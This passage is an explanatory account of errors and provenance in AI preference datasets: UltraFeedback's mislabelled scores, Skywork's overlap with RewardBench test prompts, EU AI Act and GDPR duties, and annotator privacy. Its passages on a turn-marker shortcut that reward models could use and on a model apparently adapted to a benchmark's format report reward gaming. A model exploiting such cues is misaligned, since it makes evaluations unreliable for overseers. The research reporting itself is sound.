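UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4 rather than people, shows how useful recorded reasons can be. GPT-4 evaluated four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. It rated each answer on several qualities, wrote a critique of it and gave it an overall score. *UltraFeedback* (2023) presented this as a way to collect feedback on a scale that would be hard to reach with human annotators.

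In late 2023, Argilla, a company that makes software for inspecting datasets, sorted the UltraFeedback examples by score and read some of those at the top. Several of the winning answers were very poor, and their critiques were highly negative, but their overall score was usually 10, the highest possible. Argilla found hundreds of such cases, reported the bug to the UltraFeedback team, and narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

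A false 10 is especially harmful because developers labeled the answer with the highest overall score as chosen and picked the rejected one from the other three. If four answers deserve 8, 7, 6 and 1, and the 1 is recorded as a 10, the worst answer becomes the chosen one. The 2,000 errors affected less than 1% of the answers, but they could have led to the wrong chosen answer for about 3% of the prompts.

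The UltraFeedback team explained on the dataset's page how it corrected wrong scores. It found 2,628 answers with an overall score of 10, many of which should have had a 1. The team changed the score to 1 if an answer's separate ratings averaged 2 or less out of 5, and kept the 10 if they averaged more than 4. It had the rest scored again, using the original critiques.

Finding and fixing the errors both depended on information that training didn't need. If the dataset had contained only a winner and a loser for each prompt, Argilla couldn't have compared the scores with the critiques, and the team would have had to judge all the suspect answers from scratch.

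### What happened when Argilla replaced the labels

Without waiting for the repair, Argilla ignored the overall scores and averaged GPT-4's four separate ratings to make new labels. It used these to train Notus, a 7-billion-parameter model that it released on 1 December 2023. Argilla followed the recipe that Hugging Face's H4 team had used for Zephyr-7B-beta, which was trained on the faulty overall scores. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, the preference data was the only difference between the two models.

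| Test | Zephyr (faulty scores) | Notus (averaged ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 90.60% | 91.42% |
| Average of seven academic tests | 52.15 | 52.89 |

These differences are small. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so Notus's lead there amounts to about seven answers. TruthfulQA, one of the academic tests, is also unreliable here because researchers at the Allen Institute for AI found some of its prompts in UltraFeedback. Without that test, the averages are 51.3 for Zephyr and 52.6 for Notus.

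The comparison is also weak evidence about the bug's effect. The chosen answer changed for about half of the prompts, and the false 10s can explain only about 3 percentage points of that. Most of the change came from using the average of four ratings instead of one overall score. To measure the bug's effect, someone would have had to train a third model on the repaired overall scores. Argilla said it was keen to compare the two methods once the data was fixed.

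Argilla could identify Zephyr as affected because Hugging Face had published the training recipe and the preference file. Argilla also lists Tulu among the models that used UltraFeedback. The Allen Institute for AI released Tulu 2 in November 2023, before the repair, so it probably learned from the same faulty scores.

It's harder to tell which scores later models used. The team put the repaired scores in the same dataset under the same name, and other groups had already made their own versions of the labels. If a paper names only "UltraFeedback", its models could have been trained on any of these versions.

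Hugging Face, which hosts the UltraFeedback dataset, gives each edit an identifier and a link to the previous edit. In the history of Argilla's model card, for example, an early version stated that the bad answers had the highest score. A later edit by dvilasuero changed this to "for most cases it was the highest". A researcher who recorded the identifier of the UltraFeedback version they downloaded would have removed any doubt about which scores they used, but a paper's readers can't recover that identifier from the dataset's name.

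### Skywork's labels overlapped with a test

Skywork AI released its first preference dataset in September 2024. It contained 81,973 pairs from existing public datasets. People had labelled about 17% of the pairs, and GPT-4 or an automatic scoring model had labelled the rest. Reward models trained on the dataset took first and seventh place on the RewardBench leaderboard (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024, *Skywork-Reward*).

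Lambert, one of the creators of RewardBench, then discovered that some of its test prompts were in the training data. *MagPie RewardBench Contamination* describes his search for prompts that shared at least seven consecutive words. He found matches for 673 RewardBench prompts, 530 of which were about mathematics or code. The overlap affected 5,402 pairs in Skywork's data.

Apparently nobody had copied the test on purpose. Most of the overlapping pairs came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset made by giving Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat template and having it generate the user's question. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of these prompts and that the model reproduced them. A log of judgments would have caught this only if it also recorded where each prompt came from, including the model that generated it.

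The Skywork team removed 4,957 pairs that overlapped with a test, all from Magpie Ultra, and released the remaining 77,016 as version 0.2. It left in 445 overlapping pairs scattered among the other sources. The removed labels may have been correct, but training on pairs that overlap with a test can make its results meaningless, so "overlaps with a test" should be a listed reason for excluding a pair.

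Liu and colleagues retrained both reward models on version 0.2. Training on test prompts usually inflates a score, so removing them should have lowered it. Instead, it rose:

| Reward model | RewardBench score, v0.1 | RewardBench score, v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.5 | 93.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 93.8 | 94.3 |

Some categories improved, but the smaller model got worse at ordinary chat and the larger one got worse at difficult chat questions. Removing the remaining overlapping pairs as well barely changed the results. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs reflected preferences that differ from those in RewardBench, but they didn't check the individual pairs. They also used a small validation set to decide when to stop the new training runs, which may have contributed to the improvement.

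Another possible explanation emerged later. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that in every pair from Magpie Ultra, the rejected answer contained a marker that opens a turn in a conversation, while the chosen answer didn't. A reward model could therefore identify the chosen answer from the marker alone. Removing 4,957 of these pairs might have weakened that shortcut slightly, but version 0.2 still has about 22,800 of them, roughly 30% of the dataset. A version number identifies the data a model learned from, but the newest version can still have serious faults.

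### Later work on both versions

Skywork released the first version of its dataset without a version number and added "v0.1" only after releasing v0.2, as Zhilin Wang explains in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025). Both versions have "80K" in their names, although v0.2 contains 77,016 pairs.

Confusion still arises when a paper doesn't say which version of the labels it used. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes its training data as "Skywork Reward Preference 80K" without giving a version in that description. By contrast, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) specifies v0.2. Its 9-billion-parameter reward model averaged 66.9 on the RM-Bench benchmark, close to the 67.6 of Skywork's own 27-billion-parameter model. Both models used v0.2, so readers can rule out different label versions as the reason for the gap.

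The models trained on v0.1 also remained in use. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) and *AdaJudge* (2026) both compare their methods with the original Skywork models, which may be reasonable since many earlier papers did the same. But *AdaJudge* also lists URM, a reward model built on top of the original Skywork model. Like chatbot C2 in the tax example, URM inherited the influence of the old labels from another model, so someone who searched only for models trained directly on v0.1 could miss it.

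Many people moved to the new version. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) evaluated 27 models in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, and the smaller Skywork model trained on v0.2 was one of the two most downloaded dedicated reward models.

RewardBench's maintainers responded by flagging leaderboard models they knew had trained on the overlapping data. Wang points out that a flag like this penalises developers who publish their data, while those who keep it secret are unlikely to get one. Skywork itself didn't release the much larger dataset behind its second series of models.

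Wang looked for signs of overfitting in those models without seeing their data. One part of the JudgeBench benchmark tells models to repeat their final answer letter five times. Wang removed this instruction and the repeated letters, a change that shouldn't affect whether an answer is correct. The models trained on v0.1 and v0.2 lost 5.5 and 5.8 percentage points, but the best model of the new series lost 13.6. This suggests it had adapted to the benchmark's format. With only 154 questions and no training data to inspect, Wang couldn't establish why.

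### What documentation asks for

*Datasheets for Datasets*, a widely cited proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues from 2018, asks dataset creators to answer a standard list of questions. The questions on maintenance cover much of what went wrong in these two cases:

- Who maintains the dataset, and how can people contact them?
- Is there a list of known errors?
- Will anyone update it, for example to correct labels, and how will users find out?
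- If the data relates to people, are there limits on how long it may be kept?
- Will older versions remain available?
- Can other people contribute, and who checks their contributions?

The datasheet also includes questions about whether people who consented to the collection of their data can withdraw that consent, and whether there is a list of papers or systems that use the dataset. Such a list would have helped Argilla and Lambert find the affected models. A datasheet describes a dataset as a whole, though. It can record that 2,000 labels changed in December, but it won't list those labels or who approved the changes.

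### What developers disclose

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examines the public documentation of six families of language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. It asks ten questions about each, such as who chose the goals, how the company hired annotators, whether it filtered their labels, and whether it published them.

The documents mostly explained how annotators gave their judgments and how the company used the data in training. They contained much less about how the company selected and trained annotators, where the prompts came from, and how it filtered the data. Chalkidis also found that recent documents disclosed less about how human feedback was collected.

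None of the survey's ten questions covers whether a company changes labels after collecting them or records which version each model used, so the results don't show whether these companies keep audit trails. They may keep them without saying so publicly.

Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with completely open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. One obstacle is that vendors' contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data. A developer bound by such a contract could still publish a snapshot's hash. The hash wouldn't let outsiders read the labels, but a regulator or court that later obtained the file could use it to check that the file was the one the developer had identified.

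### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed data rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 10 requires providers to manage how they collect, label, clean and update training data. The data must be relevant, representative enough and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Article 17 requires providers' quality management systems to cover data labelling, storage and retention.

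The provider must also write technical documentation and keep it for ten years after putting the system on the market. Annex IV lists the contents, including "datasheets" that cover the origin of the training data, the labelling procedures and the cleaning methods. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but these logs cover how the system operates, not how annotators labelled its training data.

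These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

A general-purpose chatbot isn't automatically high-risk, but the company that develops the underlying model has had separate duties since 2 August 2025. It must document where its training data came from and how it selected and cleaned the data, and give the documentation to the authorities on request. It must also publish a summary of its training content.

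The Act doesn't explicitly require a provider to record each judgment separately, or to keep a hash that connects a model to its labels. A provider could describe its labelling procedure accurately and still be unable to find out who reversed a particular label. But it would then have trouble showing that it had corrected a known error, so the duty to manage data well gives it a practical reason to keep better records.

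### Correction and erasure under the GDPR

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people rights over data about themselves, which may include the labels they write. In the 2017 *Nowak* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data, and noted that the comments were also information about the examiner. An annotator who compares two answers and explains the choice is in much the same position as the examiner, so the GDPR probably covers the entry for as long as someone can connect it to the annotator.

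Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected without undue delay. In *Nowak*, the court ruled that candidates can't use this right to correct wrong answers after an exam, because the answers accurately record what they knew at the time. They could use it if, for example, someone had mixed up the scripts and recorded another candidate's answers as theirs.

Applied to labels, this reasoning suggests that an annotator could demand a correction if a software bug had recorded the opposite of their choice. An annotator who had changed their mind probably couldn't, since the old label would still accurately record their earlier opinion. This is an inference, because the court wasn't considering AI training. But the log needs to distinguish recording errors from changes of mind anyway.

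Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure in some situations, such as when they withdraw their consent and the company has no other legal basis for keeping the data. Exceptions include legal claims and some scientific research. A company normally has one month to respond to a request and can extend this by two months if the request is complex. If it has passed the data on, it must tell each recipient about the correction or erasure unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A record of who received each snapshot makes it much easier to notify them.

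The law is less clear about models already trained on the data. Under Article 7, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that authorities must judge each case. If a developer trained a model on data it had processed unlawfully, an authority could order the developer to delete the data or even, where proportionate, the model.

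A preference label alone is unlikely to raise this problem. A reward model that has learned to score the right tax deadline higher probably reveals nothing about annotator 1. A user's thumbs-down is more sensitive because it comes with a conversation, which might mention the user's illness or employer.

### What companies do with withdrawn feedback

The large chatbot companies distinguish between future and past training. When Anthropic updated its consumer terms in August 2025, it told users they could turn off the use of their chats for training at any time. It would then stop using their stored chats in new training runs, but the data would remain in runs already under way and in models already trained.

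In its 2025 help pages, OpenAI likewise described opting out as a choice about new conversations. It also warned that if a user who had opted out rated an answer, it might use the whole conversation for training. Someone who clicks thumbs-down to complain about an answer may not realise that this also shares everything they wrote earlier in the conversation.

According to Google's 2025 privacy information for Gemini, Google kept chats seen by human reviewers, along with related feedback, for up to three years even if the user deleted their activity. It stored these chats separately and disconnected them from the user's account.

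None of these policies promised to retrain a model when someone withdrew feedback, which is understandable because retraining for each request would cost far more than one rating is worth. But a user who reads "delete" may expect more than the removal of a stored copy. Companies could tell users when the next training run will use the data, so that they know how long they have to withdraw their feedback.

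Disconnecting feedback from accounts protects users if the data leaks, but once the company has removed every link, it can't find a particular person's feedback when they ask to withdraw it. A company could keep the link in a separate, restricted file until training begins, then delete it. Users could then withdraw feedback while withdrawal still had its full effect.

### How much to keep about annotators

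A full history is useful for finding errors, but it also shows when annotators start and stop work, how quickly they decide, and how often they correct themselves. The reasons they give may also reveal their views on religion, abortion or a war, especially if the developer keeps thousands of judgments under one name.

Keeping every correction next to an annotator's name forever can invade annotators' privacy and also make the labels worse. If managers use the log to decide whom to dismiss, annotators have good reason to leave their mistakes uncorrected. Annotator 1, for example, might not have reported that the tax deadline was wrong. A developer that wants honest corrections should keep the log out of routine performance reviews and use it to examine annotators' conduct only when it suspects fraud.

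Most of the tracing doesn't require names. If the log lists a saboteur as "annotator 17", the developer can exclude all 500 of their labels and find the affected models without knowing who they are. Only a few people need access to the list that matches numbers to names, for example to pay annotators or respond to a request under the GDPR. While that list exists, the developer should still treat the log as personal data.

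Replacing annotators' names with numbers protects them less well if the developer publishes the log with details about them. Suppose a team of 40 is spread evenly across five countries and four age groups, which makes 20 combinations. On average, about 5 people will be the only member of their combination, and a colleague could easily recognise them. If the log also lists gender, recorded as one of two options, about 15 will be. Publishing these details only as totals for the whole team would reduce the risk, but researchers could no longer study whether, say, older annotators judged refusals differently.

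Erasure requests are a problem for a log designed to keep everything. If the chained hashes are computed directly from an annotator's name and explanation, deleting either breaks the chain. The developer can instead store personal details in a separate file and log only a hash of them combined with a long random number. After an erasure request, the developer deletes the details and the random number. The remaining hash keeps the chain intact, and without the random number nobody can use it to test guesses about the deleted text.

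Each erasure removes evidence. If the developer had erased annotator 1's explanation on day 8, the reviewer on day 25 would see a proposal to change A to B with no reason and no link to the tax authority's page. To preserve the evidence, the developer could store facts about the answers separately from facts about the annotator. It could then delete the annotator's name, working hours and opinions but keep the link to the official deadline, which contains nothing personal.
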